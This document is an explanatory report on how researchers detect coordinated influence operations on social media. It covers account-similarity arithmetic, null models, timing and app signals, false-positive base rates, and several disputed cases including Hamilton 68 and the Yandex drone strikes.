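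A small example shows the arithmetic. Account A shares items 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B shares 2, 3, 4 and 5, and account C shares 4 and 9. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. For simple lists like these, it is the number of items in common divided by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths:

- A and B have three items in common, so their similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75.
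- A and C have one item in common, so their similarity is 1 ÷ √(4 × 2) = 0.35.

Now give each item a weight of ln(3/n), where 3 is the number of accounts, n is the number that shared the item and ln is the natural logarithm. All three accounts shared item 4, so its weight is ln(1) = 0. Items 2 and 3 get ln(3/2) = 0.41, and items 1, 5 and 9 get ln(3) = 1.10. The top of the fraction becomes the sum of the squared weights of the common items. The bottom becomes the square root of the product of each account's own sum of squared weights:

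- For A and B, the common items add up to 0.33 and each account's own items to 1.54, so their similarity is 0.33 ÷ 1.54 = 0.21.
- A and C have only item 4 in common, so their similarity is 0.

If item 4 is the *Harbour Courier*'s article about the bribe, C could be a resident who shared a story everyone was talking about, and the weighting correctly removes the link between C and A. The similarity of A and B also falls sharply, but only because two sharers out of three accounts is a large proportion. If the data included another 9,997 accounts that had shared none of these items, the same formula would give A and B a similarity of 0.71.

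Researchers use slightly different weights. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts. This weight never reaches zero, and for the three accounts above it gives 0.53 and 0.15.

The choice of cutoff matters more. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores, which left 542 of the 49,333 accounts compared, grouped into 11 clusters. A cutoff this strict removes most coincidences. But keeping a fixed proportion of scores always leaves some pairs, even in data without any operation, so clusters alone are not evidence of one.

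The last step, reading the posts, is therefore essential. In one test, Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times, and found 7,879. One cluster of six accounts had passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Inspection showed that the accounts were imitating fundraising campaigns to try to take money from both sides, although the pattern could also have come from a political operation.

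### Similarity that arises by chance

Two very active accounts will share many of the same items even if their owners have no connection. To estimate how many, Silva and colleagues use a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like without coordination. It roughly preserves how much each account shares and how popular each item is, but randomizes which accounts share which items. The p-value of a real pair is the proportion of 100,000 random draws that are at least as similar.

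In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. A value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The typical similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for accounts with 500, so a researcher who kept every pair above 0.7 would have included many people who merely tweeted a lot.

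A low p-value is weak evidence that any one pair of accounts is coordinated. Fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban data had p-values below 0.01, and about 1% of unrelated pairs would have values that low by chance. The method therefore combines evidence by multiplying an account's p-values across retweets, hashtags and links, and then across all the accounts it is paired with.

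The researchers tested this on nine operations that Twitter had identified and on ordinary accounts that posted about related subjects around the same time. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from nearly 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary users tended to look more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

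These scores cover only accounts with enough activity to compare. Roughly 4,900 of about 9,800 operation accounts qualified, and in another of the Iranian operations only 227 of 2,519 did. A quiet account held in reserve by an operator would not get a score.

Combining several traces helps because operations divide their work. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) found that a single trace might reveal only part of an operation. It merged the networks from different traces and ranked accounts by their centrality rather than by the strength of individual links. This raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation, by an average of 0.42. When Pote and colleagues tried the approach on their own data, the merged networks contained at least 60% of all possible links, and an account's centrality was not very informative. They attributed this to treating weak and strong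 links as equally meaningful.

### Apps that several campaigns used

In their main study, Pote and colleagues examined the apps themselves, using data on 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They excluded apps with very few users and general ones such as Twitter's own, which left 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and 21 million tweets. They then looked for apps with similar names, apps with the same users and accounts with the same mix of apps.

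The largest family had 48 apps, each named "erased" followed by a number, and 1,453 accounts from 12 campaigns had used them. One app, erased40502, appeared in operations from countries including Turkey, Russia, Cuba and Serbia. The researchers think a business probably rented the apps to different clients, but they could not confirm this because the apps are no longer accessible.

The reuse is real, but there are other possible explanations. This part of the study included only accounts from known operations, so it can't rule out that an app appeared in many operations because it was once popular with the general public. If "erased" was a label for deleted apps, the shared name would not be evidence of a common owner. The daily activity of different apps in the family was also almost uncorrelated, which fits a rental service for unrelated clients and a set of unrelated apps equally well.

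App names that imitate real ones are clearer evidence of deception. Accounts in a Saudi operation posted through apps that were called "Twitter for I phone 0" and "Twitter for Android" but were not Twitter's. Another app copied the name "Tweetbot for iOS" but used a Greek capital omicron for the letter O. A reader glancing at the label under a tweet would have thought a person had sent it from an ordinary phone.

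The apps also showed that the accounts were centrally controlled. Five of them, including "HelperT" and "T-Support", shared a pool of 12 IRA accounts, which only retweeted. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts promoted both real newspapers, such as the *Guardian*, and the agency's own city news feeds, including @TodayPittsburgh, so readers would have seen the two side by side.

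A shared tool does not always mean a shared operator, however, since anyone could use a commercial service such as Twibble.io.

The researchers tested whether app data improves detection by adding it to five other traces across 26 campaigns. The median AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.64, with an improvement in every campaign except the Cuban one. At an AUC of 0.64, an ordinary account still scores as more suspicious than an operation's account over a third of the time.

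### The same habits in different countries

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, explain why coordination leaves traces. Organisers want messages that look like the work of many independent citizens. The people they pay have little personal interest in the cause, and know better than their managers how hard they are working. Copying a message into several accounts is easier than writing as several different people, so workers will copy unless someone checks closely.

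The researchers tested this on 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets each. They linked two accounts if both posted the same text within one minute, or if they retweeted the same posts within a minute of each other at least ten times. On average, this rule caught 74% of a campaign's accounts.

A rule that catches most operators is useful only if it flags few other users. For some campaigns, the researchers therefore chose a comparison group of ordinary users from the target country who tweeted about as much as the operation's accounts. They also chose a more demanding comparison group of users who had tweeted the same hashtags as the campaign at the same time. In the IRA's American campaign, the rule caught more than 80% of the agency's accounts and about 1% of the comparison users.

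They also examined a German campaign in which people encouraged one another to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, but they posted identical messages at the same moment no more often than random users did. Real supporters tend to pick up an idea from friends over hours or days and put it in their own words. Looking for accounts that retweeted one another worked less well, because real supporters often do that too.

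The campaigns also tended to post most during office hours, while ordinary users were busier in the evening. Activity fell at weekends in countries with a Christian background and on Fridays in campaigns associated with Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

The 74% figure depends on Twitter's identification of the accounts, and Twitter may have used similar patterns to find them. Schoch and colleagues partly guarded against this by including a 2012 South Korean secret service campaign, for which the account names came from agents' laptops. The result is also hard to compare with the lower scores from Silva and colleagues, who ranked accounts without considering when they had acted, whereas Schoch and colleagues measured the proportion of accounts caught by a single rule based on timing.

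Operators also change their habits over time. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared earlier and later campaigns from the same countries. Accounts in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns of 2019 rarely shared the same link at nearly the same time, but those in a Chinese campaign of 2020 and an Iranian one of 2021 did so about as much as those in a Russian campaign of 2018. A program trained on the timing of the earlier campaigns would have learned the wrong pattern for the later ones.

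### Recognising an operation without reading its posts

Two studies from 2026 used behaviour alone to identify IRA accounts on Reddit. In February, Schneider and colleagues analysed more than 38 million actions from 2015 to 2018 by 12,064 users, 99 of whom were on Reddit's list of IRA-linked accounts. They recorded each user's sequence of actions, such as starting a thread or replying to someone, along with the responses the user had received. They then estimated what each user tended to do in each situation and trained a program to separate the IRA accounts from the others.

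The best version had a median macro-F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a program that used the text of the posts. A group's F1 score combines the share of accounts assigned to the group that belonged there with the share of the group's accounts that were found. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for IRA accounts and ordinary users. Because fewer than one user in a hundred was on Reddit's list, the score for ordinary users was probably close to 100% and the score for IRA accounts about 90%.

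Behaviour had a much bigger advantage over text when there was little data on an account. After three actions, behaviour scored 91.4% and text scored 74.2%. The agency's accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas newcomers to Reddit usually begin by replying to other people.

The program consistently missed three IRA accounts, which mostly replied to threads rather than starting them. Their posts contained no obvious sign of state influence. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Reddit listed the accounts by mistake, that it had technical evidence outsiders cannot see, or that employees kept the accounts for personal use or as cover.

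Operators could also weaken the method by acquiring other people's accounts. The researchers simulated accounts that passed from an ordinary user to an operator. Behaviour scored 90.1% and text 88.1% when the ordinary user produced the first tenth of the activity, but behaviour lost its advantage when that share was half, scoring 86.1% to text's 86.6%.

All the training and test accounts came from the same operation, so these scores do not show how well the program would perform on another. In November, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the IRA's Twitter accounts and applied them to 96 of its Reddit accounts. These models used only the time and type of each action. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.94, while a text model's AUC fell from 0.98 when trained on Reddit to 0.81 when trained on Twitter.

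Most of the success in detection came from the time of day at which accounts posted. Posting volume was misleading, because the IRA's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit. A rule that treated busy accounts as suspicious would have ranked the Reddit accounts in almost exactly the reverse order.

The two studies differ on why the agency posted when it did. Schneider and colleagues found a peak between noon and 2 pm Greenwich time, which is morning on the American east coast, and suggested that operators wanted to shape the day's discussions early. Those hours are also mid-afternoon in Moscow. Tian and Rizoiu found that the agency's English-language and Russian-language Twitter accounts posted at almost identical hours, which favours the simpler explanation that staff posted while they were at work. The American indictment described night shifts, however, so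 some employees may have timed their posts to their audience's day.

#### New operations and new platforms

Models had mixed success on operations they weren't trained on. A model trained only on the hours when an Iranian operation was active each day scored 0.79 or 0.88 at ranking the IRA's Reddit accounts, depending on the type of model, probably because the two operations kept similar hours. A model trained on a Venezuelan operation scored only 0.56 or 0.38.

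Within Twitter, models of actions and pauses did far better. Whichever operation they were trained on, they scored 0.96 or higher at ranking accounts from other operations above ordinary ones. The comparison was partly easy, since ordinary accounts typically waited almost two days between actions, while the IRA's English-language accounts waited one minute. Speed can't be the only explanation, because the models also picked out accounts tied to Russian military intelligence, which posted 3.6 times a day.

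The models were much worse at telling operations apart. The model trained on Venezuelan accounts gave higher scores to IRA accounts than to Venezuelan ones. The models detect something like organised production, which a company's press office might also show.

Moving a model to another platform also requires a new cutoff. A cutoff chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary accounts on Twitter. On Reddit itself, a cutoff that flagged 5% of ordinary accounts caught 68% or 43% of the IRA's accounts, depending on the model. Across a whole platform, 5% of users would be far more accounts than any operation runs.

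### When every message is different

A language model can easily reword a campaign's posts so that copied text no longer gives it away. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this matters. They collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels and added AI-written campaigns about fictional events. Each campaign used between 5 and 20 invented channels, which hid their campaign posts among ten ordinary ones a day. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

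The table gives the AUC of each detector when a campaign left the relevant clue and when it avoided doing so.

| What the detector looks for | Clue present | Clue avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 after rewording |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | About chance without links |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
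| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vaguely worded post a day |

The detector for similar meaning even matched posts in English with versions in Russian. For quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, so although its results look respectable, they would disappoint an analyst with time to check only ten. The other channels were real ones that resembled one another, for example because they relayed the same news agencies.

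In a second test, the researchers replaced the real channels with simulated ones, also written by a language model. Every detector then failed, and the one that looked for posts with similar meaning scored only about 0.6. The simulated channels reacted to the same news in the same style, so they were already about 40 times more alike than the real ones. Ordinary people's use of AI could also make real channels more alike and coordination harder to detect, though probably to a lesser degree, because the public uses many models and the simulation used only one.

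X-Troll, a text detector by Tian and colleagues, looks for habits of persuasion across an account's posts rather than repeated wording. It also highlights the words that most influenced its decision so that a person can check them. It was trained on posts by human writers, and text generated by a language model might not show the same habits.

Timing patterns are more durable signals than wording, but some are easier to change than others. An operator can spread posts over six hours by setting a schedule. Hiding a working day is harder, because the operator has to pay people to work at night or trust software to run unsupervised. Relying on software has become easier now that it can also write the posts, and a fully automated operation may have no working hours at all.

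Shared infrastructure can be evidence of coordination even when there is no text to compare, as with Doppelganger's wordless quote-posts. But usually only the platform can see which accounts share a device, an internet address or an app.

### Data that researchers have lost

Researchers could not repeat the app study with current posts because X no longer reveals which app sent a post. Pote and colleagues also describe its API as extremely expensive for researchers. X has stopped offering the archives of removed operations that Twitter once published, so new studies rely on copies saved earlier.

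Most of the data with reliable labels dates from before 2022. The operations Pote studied ended by 2021, and Schneider's Reddit data stops in 2018. Tian and Rizoiu could recover only 146 of the 944 accounts on Reddit's list, and these tended to be the more active ones. Schoch, Silva, Pote, and Tian and Rizoiu all used accounts that Twitter had identified, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

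Researchers can still collect recent posts from some platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million Telegram messages from March to August 2025. But Telegram doesn't publish lists of the operations it removes, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to invent campaigns to test their detectors.

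## How operations are told apart from organic hostility

The morning after the *Harbour Courier* publishes its story, the leader of the "no" campaign might find 900 insulting replies. Some come from the employee in the rented office, some from bots, and others from residents who believe the story about the bribe. Many of the replies use the same words. Comparing accounts for similarity can narrow the search for those run by the operation, but people acting on their own also behave alike when the same news makes them angry.

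### Identity and coordination

Two questions separate most cases. Are the people behind the accounts who they appear to be, and are they acting together?

| | Acting separately | Acting together |
|---|---|---|
| True identity | A spontaneous pile-on: residents read about the bribe and each send an angry reply | A fan campaign: members of a singer's fan club agree to post the same hashtag at 8 pm |
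| False identity | A lone false account: a councillor invents a local mother who praises the councillor's speeches | An influence operation: one employee poses as the docker, the economist and the mother of two |

A pile-on can do serious harm without an organiser. WPSU's *Crowdsourcing Reality* (2026), a programme about Kate Starbird's research, describes how thousands of people, many of them trying to help, helped build a false accusation against a man who had nothing to do with a bombing.

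Real cases don't always fit into one cell. A pseudonym doesn't count as a false identity here, because someone who posts as "harbour_rat" hides their name without claiming to be a docker. Fans may use spare accounts to push their hashtag, which makes part of an otherwise open campaign deceptive. People who coordinate false accounts may be selling fake investments, so a campaign is an influence operation only if it also aims to sway opinion or politics.

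For the top row, investigators also need to ask whether somebody is secretly organising or funding people who use their own names, as the Internet Research Agency (IRA) did when it hired Americans for its Florida rallies.

### Signs that prove little alone

Abuse, repetition, shared slogans and new accounts are common among real users, though they often lead people to suspect that a crowd is fake.

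The Washington Post's *Who Hates Star Wars for Its Newfound Diversity* reported that offensive language rose from 6% to 12% of tweets when the subject was Rose Tico, the series' first nonwhite female lead. The software classified the words in tweets, so its results don't show whether fans or paid trolls wrote them. Operators also have good reasons to be polite. The economist in the port example never insults anyone, and most of the leaked posts by Chinese government employees were cheerful.

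Real campaigners also repeat messages on purpose, so copied text is weak evidence of an influence operation. Since at least 2014, the Patriotic Journalist Network (PJNET), a group of conservative American activists, has had tools that help its members post prepared messages and pictures. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) reports that the group coordinated its tweets and automated some of them to make conservative messages go viral. A program that looked for copied text could easily have flagged these activists. A shared hashtag is even weaker evidence, since hashtags are meant to be shared by strangers.

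A new account looks like a more promising sign of an operation, but flagging new accounts could still catch mostly ordinary users. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, studied accounts that replied to tweets under attack. The median age was about four and a half months for the operations' accounts and just over two years for ordinary ones. Operations ran 7,670 of the accounts, so about 3,835 of theirs were younger than four and a half months. If just 1% of the 874,248 ordinary accounts were that young, there would be about 8,700 of them, more than twice as many.

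Several weak signs together don't necessarily amount to strong evidence, because they can have a common cause. A resident who joins a platform out of anger over the port will have a new account, may well be abusive and will probably copy the hashtag everyone else is using.

### Stronger signs and who can see them

A sign is strong if real users would rarely produce it, even when angry and well organised. The table lists five such signs, roughly from strongest to weakest.

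| Sign | Innocent explanations to rule out | Who can usually observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Common control: one person or team runs accounts that pose as strangers | Relatives share a computer, or an agency openly manages several clients' accounts | The platform, police with a warrant, former employees, and an AI company if the operators use its chatbot |
| Concealed payment: somebody secretly pays for posts that look spontaneous | A campaign employs people who disclose their jobs | Banks, courts, leakers and undercover reporters, and the platform if the payment is for adverts |
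| Shared infrastructure: accounts or sites use the same devices, addresses, apps or servers | People share an office network or use the same commercial service | The platform for accounts, and anyone for the public records of websites |
| Persona switching: an account takes on a different identity | The owner sells the account or simply changes its name and interests | The platform, and anyone who saved earlier versions |
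| Improbable timing: accounts act together too quickly or too regularly | People schedule posts or react to the same breaking news | Anyone who can collect posts with their exact times |

Common control comes first because it is close to the definition of an operation. Once an investigator knows that one employee writes as a docker, an economist and a mother, it no longer matters how convincing each persona is.

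Concealed payment shows that there is a hidden organiser, but the person paid may also believe the message. Forty accounts run from a single phone are hard to explain innocently, while a shared web host is weaker evidence because it can have many unrelated customers. A change of persona is suspicious when an account moves from Kermit the Frog to religion and politics, as one of the IRA's did, but accounts also change owners for ordinary commercial reasons.

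Timing is the least reliable of the five unless the pattern is extreme. The IRA's accounts on Reddit acted in quick bursts but also went silent more often than ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues found that a silence of over 72 hours followed 4.4% of the agency's actions and 1.3% of ordinary users' actions. These differences help when a researcher has hundreds of actions to compare, but an investigator can learn almost nothing from one quick reply or one long silence. Of the 99 listed accounts, 18 formed a group with habits fairly close to those of ordinary users, although they still started far more threads.

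Outsiders can most easily see the signs near the bottom of the table. Platforms usually hold the strongest evidence, and Holnburger (2026) points out in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine* that outsiders can hardly check which accounts platforms identify or how reliable their methods are. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to give researchers access to public data and, under certain conditions, to internal data, but Holnburger writes that applications are often slow and platforms frequently refuse them. Somebody who posts a screenshot of ten similar replies as proof of a bot attack therefore usually has weak evidence, even if the accusation is right.

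None of these signs identifies the sponsor, which requires separate evidence.

### Coordinated replies to one target

An operation that floods one person with replies is especially easy to confuse with a pile-on. Pote, Elmas and colleagues examined this tactic in 43 operation archives that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021. They counted a tweet as targeted if it received at least five direct replies from an operation's accounts. They found 96,041 such tweets by 15,016 targets.

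The targets tended to be prominent, with a median of 22,540 followers. Operators typically targeted only one of a person's tweets and left eight replies, with a median delay of three hours. But 54 tweets received more than 1,000 coordinated replies each.

The researchers looked up the targets of two campaigns by hand. A Serbian operation had 1,175 targets, about 648 of them in Serbia. They included 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. The operators mocked the opposition but also left supportive replies to promote President Aleksandar Vučić, so not every reply to a target was an attack. An Egyptian operation had 372 targets in several countries, with more in Saudi Arabia (74) than in Egypt (39). News organisations and journalists were again the most common targets.

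To find out what set the targeted tweets apart, the researchers compared them with tweets the same people posted after the operation last replied to them, choosing only those that had also received at least five replies. This gave 3,866 targeted and 3,866 comparison tweets from 1,507 people. Comparing tweets by the same people is sensible because a famous journalist's tweets attract more replies than most people's even without an operation. But the two sets come from different times, so changes in the news could account for some of the differences. The median targeted tweet had more replies than the median comparison tweet (31 against 22) but fewer likes (250 against 420).

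The researchers then trained two programs. The first, trained to detect targeted tweets, reached an AUC of 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5. The second, trained to detect the operation's accounts among everyone who had replied to a targeted tweet, reached 0.97. Its most useful clue was how closely an account's reply resembled other people's replies to the same tweet.

The score of 0.97 came from a test with equal numbers of operation accounts and ordinary ones. In that test, 93% of the accounts the program flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 92% of the operation accounts. In the full data, however, fewer than one replier in a hundred belonged to an operation. When a version was tested on the real proportions, 70% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 72% of the operation accounts. That works out at roughly 5,500 operation accounts caught, 2,100 missed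 and 2,400 ordinary accounts wrongly flagged.

The second version did this well only because it was much stricter. The first wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary accounts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 60,500 of the 874,248 ordinary repliers along with 7,100 operation accounts, so only about one flag in ten would have been correct.

Performance also varied between campaigns. A program trained on the Serbian operation had an F1 score of 0.89 on that operation's accounts but between 0.48 and 0.76 on other campaigns. One trained on a Honduran operation scored at least 0.89 on every campaign. A developer would not know in advance how well a program would work on campaigns it wasn't trained on.

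Pote and colleagues acknowledge that activists also coordinate replies. They warn against using the programs to label anyone as part of an operation without a thorough human check.

### Why most alarms can be false

The drop from 93% to about 10% follows from arithmetic, and the same arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and operators run 5,000 of them. A detector flags 95% of the operated accounts (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of the others (its specificity).

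- It catches 5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750 operated accounts and misses 250.
- It wrongly flags 995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900 ordinary accounts.
- It flags 24,650 accounts in total, and 4,750 ÷ 24,650 is about 19%.

The detector classifies almost 98% of accounts correctly, but four out of five accounts it flags are false positives. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for half of its flags to be correct.

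A detector's flags are much more likely to be right if investigators begin with a good lead. Suppose they examine only 1,000 accounts that shared links to a known false site, and operators run 200 of them. The same detector would catch 190 of those and wrongly flag 16 of the other 800, so 92% of its flags would be right. This is one reason platforms start from suspicious accounts and work outwards instead of scoring every account.

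Running a second test with the same error rates on the 24,650 flagged accounts also helps. About 4,513 operated accounts and 398 ordinary ones would remain flagged, so again 92% of the flags would be right. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A retired campaigner who posts all day and copies slogans could fail one test for activity and another for repetition. A check on shared devices would be more likely to clear such a person.

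The error rates in this example are also optimistic, because detectors often do worse on data their developers didn't use. Tian and Rizoiu found this when they applied a Reddit cutoff to Twitter.

Data on ordinary users can overturn a finding of coordination by showing how much interaction would have happened anyway. USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025) describes a 2023 study that claimed to have found deliberate interaction among the operations of thirteen states, including between Russia and Iran. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with several kinds of behaviour and a comparison group of ordinary users, and found no evidence that the states were coordinating.

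### When one thread contains both

These calculations treat every account as either operated or ordinary. That is reasonable for accounts but not for whole conversations, because operations and sincere users reinforce each other. Starbird and her colleagues studied three cases and called one highly orchestrated, one cultivated and one largely self-sustaining, though they saw all three processes in every case.

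The Internet Research Agency's campaign on American politics was orchestrated. About 300 accounts that posed as Black activists or white conservatives received 85% of all retweets of the agency's English-language tweets. But the agency first tweeted about Black Lives Matter some 18 months after the movement began, so it joined an argument Americans had started.

On the conservative side, the agency's accounts tweeted the hashtag of the group PJNET more than 10,000 times, mostly by retweeting people outside the agency. They retweeted one influential PJNET member over 1,140 times, and that member followed at least seven of them. A thread with the hashtag could therefore contain the same message from a sincere activist, from that activist's automated posts and from a paid troll in St Petersburg.

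The second case was a campaign against the White Helmets, volunteers who rescued people after air strikes in rebel-held parts of Syria. On Twitter, accounts that attacked the group outnumbered its supporters by about 40% and posted about three times as many tweets. Russian state media promoted some of the critics. Yet most of the core accounts among the critics seemed to belong to real activists, many of whom had come from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. A few prominent accounts appeared to belong to agents of governments or of groups such as Hezbollah, but Starbird and colleagues found it very difficult to tell these agents from the activists.

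The third case concerned conspiracy theories about attacks and disasters. The researchers thought this activity mostly sustained itself, although earlier operations had helped shape the habits and beliefs behind it.

Real users also influence operators, who watch what people are saying and repeat the parts that suit them. Operators can therefore pick up a slogan from a sincere user and spread it back to other sincere users, who have no way of knowing that an operation was involved.

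Platform rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) work poorly once real people take over a campaign, because most of those spreading it are authentic. Starbird and colleagues suggest that platforms could judge the campaign as a whole and act on material from a deliberate effort to mislead. They admit that this would mean removing or hiding posts by sincere activists. That is a serious drawback, and a government could easily abuse such a rule by finding one foreign account in a protest movement and calling the whole movement foreign. Judging each account separately is safer, even though it leaves some of the operation's messages in circulation.

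### Three disputed cases

#### Criticism of "The Last Jedi"

In 2018 Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, examined 967 accounts that had tweeted at Rian Johnson, the director of the Star Wars film "The Last Jedi". A little over a fifth of the accounts were negative. According to Gizmodo Australia, Bay concluded that 50.9% of these were "likely politically motivated or not even human".

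That phrase combines very different groups. The Verge (2018) reported that Bay had sorted the critics by hand and found 101 who simply disliked the film, 11 bots, and 33 trolls or sock puppets (accounts with false identities). If those 101 were the remaining 49.1%, there were about 206 negative accounts, of which about 61 (30%) must have been political activists and only 21% were bots, trolls or sock puppets.

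An activist who attacks a film for having too many women in it may be unpleasant but is still a real person stating their own opinion. Bay's study did not establish that most of the activists were using false identities, so they do not belong in the same group as bots. Bay also had no access to device or login data, and the number of accounts was small enough that reclassifying ten of them would have shifted the result by about five percentage points.

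News coverage exaggerated the finding. Uproxx reported that about half of the film's critics were Russian trolls. Even if all 33 trolls and sock puppets had been Russian, they would have made up 16% of the critics. Bay told The Verge he was surprised by how uncritically people had accepted the story. The Verge objected to the idea that political operatives had "weaponized" the film, which makes ordinary political talk about popular culture sound like manipulation.

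Some people probably spread false claims about the film, and others believed them. In Daily Bruin's *Morten Bay speaks on his recent paper analyzing politicization of pop culture* (2018), Bay, a Star Wars fan, recalled seeing other fans accept disinformation about the film's reception because it confirmed their view that the film was bad.

#### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

Hamilton 68 was a public website that displayed the hashtags, topics and links promoted by about 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018 to track Russian influence operations. Journalists and politicians often treated its lists as a record of what Russian bots were doing.

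The accounts had a much looser connection with Russia. The dashboard's creators began with networks that engaged with content from Russian state media and influence operations, then used software to pick the most influential accounts. They did not check every account individually. This method finds people who spread similar messages, whatever their reasons, so it was bound to include real users who agreed with those messages.

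Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the secret list and found that only 36 of 644 had been registered in Russia, according to Daily Dot. Yoel Roth, later the company's head of trust and safety, objected in an internal email that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". Other employees suggested making their criticism public. The emails came out in January 2023, more than four years after the dashboard closed (Washington Times, 2023). Matt Taibbi, the journalist who published the emails, called the dashboard a sham in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* and said that interviews with people on the list supported this.

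The Alliance for Securing Democracy replies that it never called all the accounts Russian bots. It had stated in its instructions that some were real users and many were not in Russia. It adds that some of the supposedly ordinary people on the list had contributed to the Russian broadcaster RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often promoted. It also says it tried to correct reporters who misused the data.

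The written method supports the group on the first point, but a warning that some accounts are real helps little if nobody can find out which ones. The list was kept secret, partly to protect the people on it from harassment, so they could not object and outside researchers could not check it. The project would have been easier to defend as a measure of what sympathetic accounts were sharing than as a way to track Russian influence operations.

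Twitter's count of 36 accounts registered in Russia is also an imperfect measure of how many accounts Russian operators ran. Operators often hide their location, and people in Russia can tweet on their own behalf.

The argument over the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo had a similar flaw, because foreign operators' use of the hashtag did not make it a foreign campaign. Data that Twitter later published included more than 5,000 uses by accounts the company had tied to foreign operations, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy thought that Russian-linked accounts had been responsible for only a very small percentage of the activity.

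#### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. X users soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities supporting Germany's AfD party, Reform UK and Donald Trump. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told a conference in Warsaw on 12 October that there had been less hate on social media "because there were fewer bots" (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*).

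The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet services company, showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of the traffic came from Yandex's search crawler, a bot that reads web pages so that people can search for them and has nothing to do with fake personas on X. Someone added Reform UK's logo to the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about the party.

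Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims against the company's own records of political communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 posts that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. The drop was unremarkable, since the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. None of the Western communities in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters.

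A widely shared chart appeared to show AfD-related activity falling by 56%, but it had no platform or source listed. Even if the fall was real, readers could not have judged whether it was unusual without data from normal weeks for comparison.

Graphika's totals cannot rule out a smaller effect. If operators had run 15 of the 1,037 accounts and all 15 had stopped, the change would have been too small to notice. But the posts on X had claimed a collapse, which the totals contradict. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, instead watched networks it had already linked to Russia. Those networks kept their usual weekly rhythm, according to *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026).

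Graphika saw clearer declines in Russian-speaking communities. Operators there may have lost access to services, but ordinary Russians lost access too, so the decline is hard to interpret.

Many people evidently wanted to believe that their political opponents were Russian bots. Six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views between them, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated one of the claims. The idea was doubtful even without data, because an operation that wants to look American or German has good reason not to run its accounts from a Russian company's servers.

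### An operation inside a real dispute

Covert accounts do sometimes take part in political arguments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign the company named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills.

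Their posts would have been hard to distinguish from those of real opponents. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips about the rising prices that a power grid operator paid for generating capacity. Accounts on X then posted this material with links to news stories. A fact-checker would have found that the stories were genuine, and many Americans were already making the same complaint.

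An account's appearance is a poor guide to whether it belongs to an operation. One of the operators' internal reports about Facebook recommended building trustworthy personas with everyday lives, starting with lifestyle posts and professional content, and keeping backup accounts. An account that followed this advice would be neither new nor abusive by the time it posted about a campaign topic such as electricity.

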